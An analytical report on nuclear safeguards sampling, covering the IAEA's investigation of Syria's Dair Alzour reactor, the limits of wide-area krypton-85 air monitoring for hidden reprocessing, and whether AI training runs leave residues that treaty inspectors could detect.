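The first explanation was easy to check because it involved specific objects, the reference materials used as standards for neutron activation analysis. In this technique, chemists irradiate a sample and identify its elements from the radiation it then gives off. Inspectors could compare the particles with possible sources such as these and rule them out. Uranyl nitrate, which forms when uranium dissolves in nitric acid, was harder to dismiss because chemists commonly make it when they turn yellowcake into purer uranium compounds.

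The yellowcake came from a pilot plant at Homs that purified phosphoric acid and recovered uranium as a by-product. The IAEA and the United Nations Development Programme had helped build the plant, and IAEA inspectors had seen some hundreds of kilograms of yellowcake there in 2004. In September 2010 Syria agreed to a plan of action that covered the missing material, the scientific papers and access to Homs, but its first answers did not resolve the matter. On 1 April 2011 inspectors took swipes at the plant and samples from particular batches of yellowcake.

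The IAEA then moved the question to routine inspections. "Not inconsistent" has the same limited meaning here as it did for Iran's explanations at Karaj and Fordow. The particles and the Homs yellowcake were both natural uranium, so comparing them would have had to rely largely on chemistry. The IAEA did not say how closely they matched.

In June 2009 the agency wondered whether the particles in Damascus and those at Dair Alzour were connected. Its May 2011 report treats the two questions separately and mentions no link. The Damascus swipes still worked as intended, revealing chemical work that Syria had not reported in a building that inspectors already visited, with no public accusation to guide them.

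### "Very likely" a reactor

On 24 May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building at Dair Alzour was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Most of the evidence had nothing to do with dust:

| Evidence | Source | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the building, including the part below ground | Commercial satellite images, 2001 to 2007 | Comparable to the 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea |
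| Interior exposed by the bombs | Images from two member states, and a radar image that the IAEA obtained itself | A central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, heat-exchanger rooms and a pond for spent fuel |
| Photographs of a reactor vessel | A member state | Not inconsistent with the ruin; a core with about 843 fuel channels |
| River pumps and pipes | Satellite images and the 2008 visit | Enough cooling for 25 megawatts |
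| Buried high-voltage equipment | The 2008 visit | Possibly enough power for a reactor |
| Dust | The inspectors' samples | A connection to nuclear activities |

The cooling system was the most damaging evidence, because the agency could check Syria's explanation for it. Removing 25 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 °C requires pumping about 600 litres a second, which no missile building would need. Syria said that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km to the east, but satellite images showed no connection to that plant before the bombing. They showed a return pipe from the building that reached the river downstream of the pumps, as a reactor would require. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of this pipe and laid a new one to the treatment plant.

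The IAEA also found it unlikely that Syria had used the building to assemble, store or launch missiles, partly because its openings and hatches were unsuitable for those uses.

Syria's purchases of barite, a heavy mineral added to concrete to shield against radiation, added some suspicion. Its Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, the commission stopped deliveries before the order was complete. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

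Much of the imagery came from governments with an interest in the outcome, and the United States had already publicly accused Syria when it released the photographs of the vessel. The IAEA partly compensated by getting its own radar image and comparing it with theirs. The dust was more independent evidence because IAEA inspectors had collected it and several laboratories had analysed it, but it was also the least specific, since it would have fitted a uranium store or a laboratory just as well as a reactor. The images could show a building shaped like a reactor, and the particles made it much harder to argue that the resemblance was a coincidence.

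The report acknowledged that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible and that the IAEA has to draw reasonable inferences. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency could say nothing about the three other locations because Syria had never let inspectors visit them.

### Particles at one of three locations

In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, inspectors sampled all three places. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Board in September 2025 that samples from one location contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles, some of them consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). An IAEA spokesman gave the same account in Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*.

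Some later articles, including Davenport (2026), *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, and an Associated Press report of September 2026, say that the IAEA took these samples at the bombed site. The spokesman's statement places them at the three linked locations. The location matters because particles at the reactor site would have repeated the 2008 result, whereas particles at another location showed that somebody had handled processed uranium there as well.

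The chemical form was also more informative than anything the agency had published about the 2008 particles. Converting uranium to oxide is a step in making reactor fuel. To make uranium metal, a factory normally turns the oxide into uranium tetrafluoride, the material from which Iran made its metal discs, and then reduces that to metal. Oxide can also be made into ceramic fuel, or into hexafluoride for an enrichment plant, so the particles pointed to a factory without showing which fuel it made.

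Assad fell in December 2024. Grossi presented the results to the new authorities in Damascus in June 2025, and President Ahmad al-Sharaa granted the IAEA unrestricted access. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*, the new authorities could not explain the particles, and inspectors sampled the location again that month.

### The letter of 17 July 2026

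Syria wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 to disclose a site the agency had not known about, or at least had never visited, and invited inspectors to verify any nuclear material there. It is not clear how the authorities learned of it. Axios reported that Israel and the United States had been watching a place called "Site 99" for two years, and that Israeli officials believed it held nuclear material from the reactor project. If that is the same site, intelligence probably led to it.

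Grossi and his inspectors went to Syria in mid-August. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes a location outside Damascus that held uranium metal and another that held large quantities of graphite. Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying that the team had to "tear down walls" at the uranium store and squeeze through narrow passages to reach boxes scattered around the site. The agency then installed cameras.

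Its confidential report of 1 September puts the contents at about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, and Murphy both saw the report and write that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the other 18 tonnes were scrap and waste. The rods already had their cladding, the metal casing that seals in the fuel.

The 18 tonnes of scrap make up a quarter of the metal. A country that had bought finished rods would have no reason to own that much, which supports the IAEA's finding that a plant in Syria had made the fuel.

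The amount of fuel is also consistent with the reactor that the agency had reconstructed from photographs in 2011. Dividing 55 tonnes among 843 channels gives about 65 kg per channel. If the rods were 3 cm thick, 65 kg would form a column of metal nearly 5 m long, which is reasonable for such a core. This is only a rough check because the press accounts do not give the rods' dimensions, but that much fuel would not have suited a core of 50 channels or 10,000.

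At Dair Alzour, Syrian and IAEA experts were digging up what the old government had buried. Inspectors returned on 29 August to check progress and confirmed that the cooling infrastructure uncovered so far was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that the teams had begun removing remnants of the reactor from under reinforced concrete. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports Grossi's view that the old authorities had very possibly set off explosions there to hinder an investigation.

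ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the roles that the IAEA assigned to the three linked locations:

| Location | Use, according to the IAEA | Would it shed uranium? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversion, fuel fabrication, or both | Yes |
| Second | Temporary storage of construction material | Not normally |
| Third | Temporary storage of construction materials going to or from the reactor site, and planned reprocessing | Only if contaminated material passed through |

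The table explains why two of the three locations gave no uranium in 2024. The published accounts do not explicitly identify the location with the particles as the fuel site, but the two match closely, because the particles indicated conversion and only one location had conversion as a possible use. The negative results at the other two locations were probably correct. Syria had planned to reprocess fuel at the third location, but planning alone would not have left particles there.

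### Conflicting reports of the find

Several published accounts of the discovery are wrong or doubtful. Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* dates the inspections to August 2024 and places the store in Deir el-Zour. Assad was still in power then, and Syria did not disclose the site until July 2026. The article seems to confuse the new inspections with the sampling campaign two years earlier.

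The other error is the claim that the store included yellowcake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an American official saying this a week before the IAEA's visit, and Davenport repeated it. According to Reuters and the Associated Press, the agency reported uranium metal. The official may have been misinformed or may have used the term "yellowcake" loosely. Yellowcake is a raw material with many uses, some of them civilian, and Syria had a declared source of it at Homs. Clad rods of natural uranium metal are finished fuel, and Syria had no declared reactor that could use them.

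Reports also differ on how firmly the IAEA now identifies the building. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, writes that the report confirmed it was "very likely" a reactor, but in his articles of 1 and 7 September he writes that the agency confirmed a reactor under construction. The firmer wording fits better with Zappei's quotation from the report, which lists a "nuclear reactor under construction" among the undeclared facilities. Syria has also sent the agency design information for the reactor, the fuel plant and the store, which a government would not do for a missile building.

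On 9 September the Board ended the finding of non-compliance by consensus, and the uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA seals and cameras. The decision means that the agency has no open questions about what Syria should have declared, not that it knows the whole history. Zappei and Colborne quote the Institute for Science and International Security, the American research group that Albright heads, as saying that the report did not "fill in the missing information" about reprocessing and North Korea. Grossi said that nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he called the reactor type very efficient at producing material for weapons but added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

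### How the traces hold up

In 2011 the IAEA wrote that the particles raised concern about "possible undeclared nuclear material", and the uranium store confirmed that concern. The traces had also correctly suggested that the uranium was natural and chemically processed, and by 2025 they had pointed to a conversion plant that turned out to be part of the project. None of the published results from the three linked locations has proved misleading.

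Nobody has reported testing the weapons' remains, so the IAEA has not directly disproved Syria's claim that the uranium came from missiles. But the only good argument for that claim was that the uranium needed some source other than a secret nuclear programme. With tonnes of fuel from such a programme in storage, the fuel is a better explanation for everything the missiles were supposed to explain.

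Particles could not have shown how much uranium Syria had. In Damascus, chemists had worked with tens of grams, roughly a millionth of the metal in the store, yet samples from both the research reactor and Dair Alzour contained processed natural uranium particles that Syria had not declared. A swipe with a thousand particles a micrometre across would hold 5 nanograms of uranium whether it came from a laboratory bench or a factory. The number of particles depends on how dirty the work was, how well people cleaned up and which patch the inspector wiped, none of which indicates tonnage.

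Dust from the reactor site or the fuel plant also could not have led anyone to a hidden room outside Damascus. Swipes from the store would probably have revealed uranium, since scrap and waste shed more particles than sealed rods, but inspectors needed the address and permission to enter, and under Assad they had neither. The new government gave them both and allowed the digging that uncovered the cooling system.

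The particles helped solve the case 18 years early, but only in combination with a bombed building and other countries' photographs, which were the reason inspectors had gone to Dair Alzour. The only activity that sampling discovered in Syria without a tip was small-scale work in the Damascus hot cells. For the reactor project, sampling tested what intelligence services had already alleged. This was still valuable because the IAEA could not responsibly have accused a state based on foreign intelligence alone.

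Laboratory analysis could help show where the uranium in the store came from. The yellowcake at Homs amounted to hundreds of kilograms in 2004, about a hundredth of the uranium in the store, so most of the metal must have come from somewhere else or from much larger unreported production. Impurities in the metal might identify the ore or the supplier. The IAEA could also compare them with the particles from 2008 and 2024, where those contain enough of the same elements to measure, to see whether all three came from one supply of uranium. The press accounts of its report mention no such comparison. According to them, inspectors visited two further locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, and the agency was still waiting for the results of environmental samples at the time of the report.

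## Searching a whole region for hidden plants

Inspectors could not take swipe samples at the uranium store outside Damascus because they did not know where it was. Wide-area environmental sampling is meant to find such places. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a whole region and look for traces that had drifted from a hidden plant. Kuhn and colleagues use the term for sampling across hundreds of thousands of square kilometres where no particular site is under suspicion.

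Article 9 of the additional protocol allows wide-area environmental sampling, but only after the IAEA's Board has approved the method and the procedures for using it. Jubin, Dougan and colleagues (2024), in *Results of an In-Field Validation Exercise in Support of Wide-Area Environmental Sampling*, expect that the Board will need evidence that the method works and is worth its cost. They still described approval as a future step in December 2024, so inspectors had evidently not used the provision by then. The nearest precedent is Iraq, where the IAEA monitored rivers for radioactive traces in the 1990s, but its authority there came from the ceasefire.

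### The 1999 study

In 1999 specialists from several member states finished a feasibility study for the IAEA. They estimated how far away a sample could reveal a plant that made 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. They generally assumed that no declared plant was operating nearby, which made detection easier than it would be in much of the world.

Air sampling was judged the most likely to succeed per sample. Concentrations in soil were usually too low, and results from water depended heavily on the local geography and on how the plant disposed of its waste (Schoeppner, 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). Water also requires more than one kind of sample, because tritium, technetium-99 and iodine-129 stay in the water while plutonium travels with the sediment (Wogman, Wigmosta and colleagues, 2001, *Wide-Area Aquatic Sampling and Analysis for the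 Detection of Nuclear Proliferation*).

The study concluded that a sampling network could be expensive even under the best conditions. According to Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015), the cost would depend on the type of plant, the region, and the acceptable rates of detection and false alarm. The published summaries give no figure. Swindle, Pearson and colleagues (2001), in *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring*, warned of "exorbitant costs" and looked for ways to narrow the search.

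### Krypton-85

About three in every thousand fissions in a reactor produce krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. It stays sealed in the fuel until operators cut the rods open and dissolve them. Krypton is a noble gas, so ordinary filters do not hold it and rain does not wash it out of the air. Monitors use radioactive xenon to detect nuclear tests, but it decays within days, before anyone reprocesses the fuel.

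Schoeppner reproduces the 1999 study's estimates of what a plant would release to the air while separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium from fuel that had cooled for a year. One becquerel is one decay per second:

| Substance | Amount in the fuel | Release to the air (becquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 7.5 g | 110 trillion |
| Tritium | 0.01 g | 1.3 trillion |
| Caesium-137 | 310 g | 3 million |
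| Plutonium-239 | 7,600 g | 1.6 million |
| Iodine-129 | 2 g | 1 million |

The krypton figure is easy to check. Eight kilograms of plutonium contain about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a natural-uranium reactor makes roughly one plutonium atom for each uranium-235 nucleus that splits. If 0.3% of those fissions yield krypton-85, the fuel holds 6 × 10²² krypton-85 atoms. About two in a billion of these decay each second, giving about 120 terabecquerels (trillion decays per second). Schoeppner assumes 128. Power-reactor fuel that has recently left the reactor releases at least twice as much per kilogram of plutonium.

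The atmosphere already holds about 43,000 times that amount, mostly from past reprocessing. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* gives the 2010 background as 1.36 becquerels per cubic metre in the northern hemisphere and 1.30 in the southern. Schöppner and colleagues put the northern figure closer to 1.5.

Krypton was more useful when its background level was low. In the 1950s British bombers collected air more than 6 km above the Soviet Union so that analysts could estimate how much plutonium the country had made. In the 1980s independent American scientists estimated the Soviet total from the krypton in the whole northern atmosphere, after subtracting the known American share. Such measurements can be used to estimate a country's total production over many years, but finding a plant requires catching its plume before it mixes into the wider atmosphere.

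### How far the plume carries

A rough estimate treats the plume as filling a layer of air of height h and width w, which the wind carries along at speed u. If the plant releases Q becquerels per second, the extra concentration is

c = Q / (u × h × w)

A plant that separates 8 kg of plutonium a month releases about 4.3 terabecquerels a day, or 49 million becquerels a second. If the wind blows at 5 metres per second and the release mixes through a layer 1,000 metres deep, the plume adds 1 becquerel per cubic metre when it is 10 km wide, which is equal to most of the background level. When it is 71 km wide, it adds 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre.

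Kemp and Schlosser (2008) recommended that last value as the detection limit in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, after analysing air from Tsukuba, Japan. It is 3.4 times the normal scatter of the measurements, and they calculated that about one sample in 2,000 would exceed it by chance alone.

To turn a width into a distance, suppose that the plume is a quarter as wide as the distance it has travelled. The monthly plant would then be detectable about 280 km downwind. This assumption is crude, but measurements near the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany offer a test. Kalinowski and colleagues published them in 2004, and Schoeppner lists the smallest rate of plutonium separation that was detectable at each distance:

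| Distance from Karlsruhe | Smallest detectable rate | Distance the estimate gives for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | 0.3 km |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | 6 km |
| 40 km | 200 g a week | 30 km |
| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | 150 km |

The agreement is surprisingly good for such a simple formula, given that real plumes wander and the mixed layer can be from a few hundred metres to two kilometres deep.

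The results from Japan were much less encouraging. At Tsukuba, about 60 km from the Tokai reprocessing plant, Kemp and Schlosser found a 10% chance of detecting continuous separation of 100 g of plutonium a day, rising to 50% at 300 g and 80% at 900 g. At 900 g a day, a plant would separate enough plutonium for a bomb in nine days. According to the formula, the whole plume from such a plant is well above the detection limit at 60 km, so detections were missed mainly because the wind carried the plume elsewhere. Consistent with this, Kemp and Schlosser found that the weather largely determined the result.

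Wind and terrain also limit what outsiders can detect. Schoeppner modelled Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona with an output of 18 kg of plutonium a year and found that a station in south-western Jordan would detect its krypton on about 10% of days. At Yongbyon in North Korea, hills and prevailing winds keep the plume close to the plant. If the plant separated 8 kg in two months, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, would register krypton on about 15% of the days when the plant released it. In the 1990s Russia's embassy in Pyongyang housed detection equipment supplied by the CIA. Schoeppner says analysts have assumed the equipment measured krypton.

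### False alarms from declared plants

A raised krypton reading shows that somebody is reprocessing fuel upwind, most likely at a known plant. In Schoeppner's model, the French plant at La Hague releases about 226,000 terabecquerels a year. Its daily release is nearly five times the total a hidden plant would release in making one bomb's worth of plutonium. La Hague and Sellafield in Britain together accounted for over 90% of the world's emissions. Schoeppner therefore considers a search of Europe virtually impossible, and he found that La Hague caused most of the fluctuations in krypton levels even over the Middle East. Britain was then planning to close both Sellafield plants.

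Analysts could subtract these plumes if they knew when the declared plants released their gas. Operators do not publish such detailed figures and have little incentive to start. Schoeppner therefore had to assume constant releases. Plants usually release krypton in batches, so real peaks are probably higher and false alarms more frequent than in his model.

Measurement errors add more false alarms. His Middle East study flags any sample two standard deviations above the expected level. If the errors are normally distributed, about one clean sample in 44 will exceed that threshold, so 50 samples a day would produce about one false alarm daily. Kemp and Schlosser's stricter threshold would produce about nine a year. But a stricter threshold shrinks the area in which a hidden plume is detectable, and judging from how that area changes with the size of the release, inspectors would need roughly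 twice as many samples. Measuring the same air again would reveal an instrument error, but it would not show that a plume had drifted in from France.

### Fixed stations or random samples

Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, concluded that the background seriously hampers the detection of small and medium-sized plants. The next table combines their calculations of the area over which a plume stays detectable with the distances from the simple estimate:

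| Time to separate 8 kg | Krypton released per day | Estimated distance | Average area detectable today | The same area 30 years after all declared releases end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.35 terabecquerels | 23 km | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |
| One month | 4.3 terabecquerels | 280 km | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| One week | 18 terabecquerels | 1,200 km | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |

One way to search is with permanent stations. The stations in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network are 1,000 to 2,000 km apart, which works because the xenon signal they look for stands out against a low background. Krypton stations would have to be much closer together. A square grid with 300 km spacing over 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China, would need about 110. If each cost as much as a test-ban station, the network would cost $110 million to $220 million to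 build and $11 million to $22 million a year to run. Schoeppner thinks that Europe would need hundreds of stations and that the cost would be prohibitive.

Even that grid would detect only the faster plants. A plant taking a year to separate 8 kg is detectable only within about 23 km, and only 2% of the region is that close to a station. Bringing every point within that distance would take about 9,500 stations, and the wind would still have to carry the gas to one of them. An operator who knew where the stations were could also use the weather forecast to time releases so that the gas missed them.

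Schoeppner therefore proposes sending aircraft or drones to collect air at random places, chosen on the day or the evening before. The inspectors do not need to catch the plume at once, since it is enough to detect the plant before it has separated 8 kg. If the plume covers an area a of a region of area A, each sample has a chance a/A of landing in it. To find the plant with probability P within d days, the number of samples needed per day is

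n = ln(1 − P) / (d × ln(1 − a/A))

For the monthly plant in the ten Middle Eastern countries with past, present or planned nuclear programmes, the average plume area a is 23,000 km² and the search area A is 9.8 million km². A 90% chance of detection within 30 days then requires 33 samples a day. Schoeppner simulated plants at 16 places in the region and found that about 50 a day are needed, which implies an average plume of about 15,000 km². A slow plant would require between 50 and 150 samples a day, because its operator could hide the krypton better by releasing it steadily instead of in weekly batches. Covering all 24 countries of a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons would require about 100 samples a day for the faster plants and up to 310 for the slow one.

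Three to five aircraft could collect 50 to 100 samples a day, but they would have to descend into the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere for each one, because the plume is too dilute above that. Leaving out empty desert would cut the number of samples in proportion to the area removed. Ending declared reprocessing would cut the number by 20% on average immediately, by 60% after ten years and by about 90% after thirty, as the background decayed.

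### Counting atoms instead of decays

The usual measurement of krypton-85 needs at least 200 litres of air, and German government scientists have used about 10,000 litres to improve accuracy. Technicians dry the air and trap its krypton on charcoal cooled by liquid nitrogen. They then warm the charcoal to release the gas and count its decays for 4 to 12 hours. The result has a random error of about 1% and a systematic error of about 3%.

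A litre of northern air contains about 670,000 atoms of krypton-85, but only about 120 of them decay in a day. Even a detector that recorded every decay would need almost three months to reach a 1% random error with one litre. Atom trap trace analysis counts the atoms themselves instead of waiting for them to decay. Lasers tuned to one isotope slow its atoms and hold them in a magnetic field, where they glow and a detector counts them. Catching 1.5% of the krypton-85 atoms in the litre would give 10,000 counts, enough for a 1% random error. The lasers have to be selective because only about one krypton atom in 45 billion is krypton-85.

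In 2018 Schoeppner described the technique as still under development, with samples of 1 or 2 litres and three to four hours per measurement. One instrument could process six to eight samples a day, so 50 samples a day would require seven to nine instruments. A small drone could carry the bottles. The technique would make a search cheaper but would not extend its range much, because the uneven krypton from declared plants would still hide a faint plume.

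An operator could also trap the krypton by cooling the waste gas until the krypton separates out. This can remove 99% or more of it, and at 99% the monthly plant would be detectable only within about 3 km. No reprocessing plant is known to do this routinely, so a secret plant would be running a prototype. The equipment is expensive, ozone can build up in it and explode, and a failure could release weeks of stored gas at once. Storing the fuel before reprocessing is easier but slow, because the krypton takes nearly 11 years to fall by half.

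### Enrichment plants

Enrichment releases no krypton, because it involves no fission. It releases uranyl fluoride dust, which settles and washes out in rain. The large centrifuge plant in Boyer and colleagues' estimate would lose about 68 g of uranium a year inside the building. If all of it got outdoors as particles a micrometre across and none settled, the formula gives one particle in every 290 cubic metres of air about 100 km away, where the plume would be 25 km wide.

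The largest collectors that Jubin and colleagues tested draw in 15 cubic metres of air a minute, so one of them would catch about 75 such particles in a day. It would also collect more than half a gram of ordinary dust if the air held 30 micrograms of dust per cubic metre. The natural uranium in that dust would weigh about 1,700 times as much as the plant's uranium, so analysts would have to look for single enriched particles.

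A small secret plant, like the one in the earlier example that lost five million particles, is much harder to detect. If the wind always blew towards the same collector, it would catch one particle a century at 100 km and one every five years at 5 km. If the plant lost a thousand times as much, the collector at 100 km would catch one about every five weeks. Designing a sensible network therefore requires knowing which loss rate is realistic.

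American laboratories have begun to check how particles travel outdoors. In June 2023 Jubin and colleagues released particles of ruthenium and iron nitrates from a stack at Idaho National Laboratory and placed collectors at six sites between 0.6 and 36.5 km away. Their models had predicted that the largest collectors would detect the ruthenium nearly always at sites up to 6 km away, and usually more than half the time at the two farthest sites.

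It rained almost every day in the first week of the trial's releases, and material stuck to the walls of the particle generator. In the second week the team fed in 13 times the planned amount, but about 91% of it was lost on the way, based on a measurement at the stack, so the actual release was close to the original plan. On one part of the collecting plates, the analysts counted about 40 particles containing ruthenium at 0.6 km, 13 at 1.3 km and 4 at 4.6 km.

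The stack was releasing nearly 600 g of ruthenium a year, more than eight times the estimated uranium release from the large centrifuge plant. Ruthenium was also easier to recognise than uranium because its normal background was very low. The same scans picked up particles containing uranium, which the team had not released. The collectors were small, and larger ones would catch more particles, but the count fell steeply over 4 km. The trial tested the models and equipment and was not designed to find an enrichment plant.

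### Whether to spend the money

The best argument for krypton monitoring is that a reprocessing plant can be hard to recognise from above. A 1977 memorandum from Oak Ridge described a "simple, quick" plant that used basic equipment and could separate enough plutonium for a bomb in a week. Schoeppner says that such a plant could be built into a winery or dairy within months and would look like any other factory in satellite images. If it separated plutonium at the rate described in the memorandum, its krypton plume would be large enough for random sampling to find.

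A small country is much easier to search. Schoeppner estimates that two or three random samples a day, collected by one aircraft based in a neighbouring state, could cover all of North Korea, which has an area of only 120,000 km². The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published the case for using krypton there to confirm that no hidden reprocessing continues after a disarmament deal. Two or three fixed stations near a known plant that had shut down could also show whether it had restarted.

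The argument for sampling air for krypton is weaker in a general search. Iraq's calutrons and Iran's centrifuges made no krypton. Syria's reactor had never run, so there was no irradiated fuel to reprocess and air sampling would have found nothing. A state that wants plutonium also needs either an undeclared reactor, which satellites can usually find by its shape and heat, or spent fuel from a declared reactor, which inspectors already count. Taking 50 air samples a day would produce more than 18,000 a year, about 30 times the number of environmental samples the IAEA collected in 2023. Different laboratories would analyze the air samples, but the agency would have to fund both kinds of sampling.

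The money could instead be spent at declared sites, where swipes have already revealed undeclared work. Faster swipe analysis, for example, would help inspectors at enrichment plants, which krypton sampling cannot detect. On the present figures, a wide search for krypton makes sense for a small country under a special agreement, but much less sense as a routine check on every state. Such an agreement would have to let foreign aircraft fly low over the whole country. A government that accepted this might also admit inspectors to its buildings, where swipes would reveal more than air sampling.

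## Whether AI computation leaves residues to sample

Swipe sampling can detect past nuclear activity because a plant leaves dust behind when it stops. Several researchers have proposed international limits on artificial intelligence modeled on nuclear inspections, and their inspectors might also arrive after the work was over. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the two fields have much in common, including equipment with both harmless and dangerous uses. He listed environmental sampling among the differences, because centrifuges scatter distinctive particles and he saw "no obvious analogues for AI". He made this point in one sentence and did not examine the traces that a computation might leave.

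### What the inspector would be looking for

Training builds an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers, called weights, until it handles a large set of examples well. After training, the weights make up the finished model. For a large training run, developers link thousands of accelerator chips, which are processors specialised for this arithmetic.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, about 1,300 chips would finish such a run in 90 days. Real runs are less efficient, so a developer would need more chips or more time.

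To be as useful as a uranium particle, a trace of AI computation would have to last until inspectors arrived, show which computation had taken place, and be hard for the operator to remove or for anyone to forge.

### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or roughly a kilowatt each, so the run above would use about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. Fans and water carry most of the heat away immediately, and the heat left in a concrete floor 20 cm thick escapes within a day or so, so an inspector who came a week later would find the building at an ordinary temperature.

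Heat is a useful signal while the chips are running. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A facility with 1,300 chips would draw 1.3 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues add that an operator could put the chips underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

Heat is also of little use for identifying a computation, because it depends on how hard the chips worked and hardly at all on their purpose. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime. Detailed power readings taken during the run are more informative, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these readings would be unreliable if a state were trying to disguise its work. Such a state could run unnecessary calculations to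 change the power pattern.

### Wear in chips and storage

Transistors age slightly with use, especially when hot, and flash memory wears out after a limited number of writes. Flash drives usually record how much data has been written to them. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it 1,000 times during training would add 2,000 terabytes to that total.

Wear lasts as long as the part does, and it could disprove an owner's claim that a crate of chips had never been switched on. It could not show what the chips had computed, since running a weather model would age them too, and storing a video archive could write as much data to the drives as AI work does. The operator can also replace the drives, and anyone can wear out a part by running something else on it.

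### Deleted data

A deleted file can be far more specific evidence than any uranium particle. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records its location, and its contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. A recovered log might list the training data and the date. Even a piece of the weights would be distinctive. Shavit points out that the part of a large model held on one chip could take more than 2^1,000,000 different values, so two unrelated runs would never produce the same piece by chance.

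But an operator can remove data much more thoroughly than dust. If the operator encrypted the disks, destroying the 32-byte key makes everything on them unreadable at once. The chips' working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

An inspector would have to hope that someone had carelessly left evidence behind, such as a forgotten backup or a copy on an engineer's laptop. Even then, the file's date would prove little, because whoever controls a computer can change its clock and the contents of its disk.

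### Records that other firms hold

The operator cannot wipe a utility's billing records or a chip seller's invoices, which may last for years, depending on how long each firm keeps them. These records show the scale and timing of activity but not its content, and a large declared data centre can hide a lot of undeclared computation. A centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, so the run above would be only 0.3% of the total, diluted much as a single enriched particle is in bulk analysis.

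Network firms could record how much data entered and left a data centre, but training does not require much. A trillion words of plain text take up about 6 terabytes, which fits on one disk that somebody can carry in. According to Wasil and colleagues, operators could also put a data centre inside a power plant, buy chips through shell companies or use older ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that organisations can forge financial documents, though this is harder if employees can safely report it. A government that controls its utilities could also alter their records.

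### Weights and their ancestry

A training run produces a model's weights, as a cascade produces enriched uranium, and the weights keep some traces of their history. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it a little further for a new task. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another in this way. The tester gives both models the same prompts and checks whether their outputs match more often than those of unrelated models.

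If unrelated models matched on 40% of prompts, for example, they would match on about 80 out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A suspected descendant that matched on 120 would be almost six standard deviations above that. But no fixed percentage proves descent, because heavier fine-tuning weakens the resemblance. The tester also needs the suspected parent for comparison, just as the IAEA needed uranium from Pakistan.

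Liu and Sharma (2026) note in *Training Witnesses* that language models also briefly overfit their most recent training examples and retain a rough trace of the order of their training data. An auditor can use these effects to test a developer's account of the training. A good match does not rule out additional, undeclared data, which Liu and Sharma consider the method weak at detecting.

These marks don't show where the training took place or on whose chips. A state caught with a prohibited model could say it had copied the model from abroad, much as Iran said its highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. A lineage test might support that story if the foreign model was available. The operator can also delete the weights, or copy them elsewhere first, which Shavit says nobody could detect.

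### Beside a uranium particle

| Trace | How long it lasts | Which work it shows | Can the operator remove it? | Can somebody forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium particle | Isotopic ratio practically unchanged for decades | Enrichment, and sometimes the feed | Often only in part, unless the whole site goes | Only with material of the right composition |
| Heat | Hours or days | None in particular | It disperses without help | Yes, with any electrical load |
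| Wear | As long as the part | Only how heavily someone used it | Yes, by replacing the part | Yes, by running other work |
| Deleted data | Until someone overwrites it or destroys the key | Potentially every detail | Yes, completely | Yes, by writing a false file |
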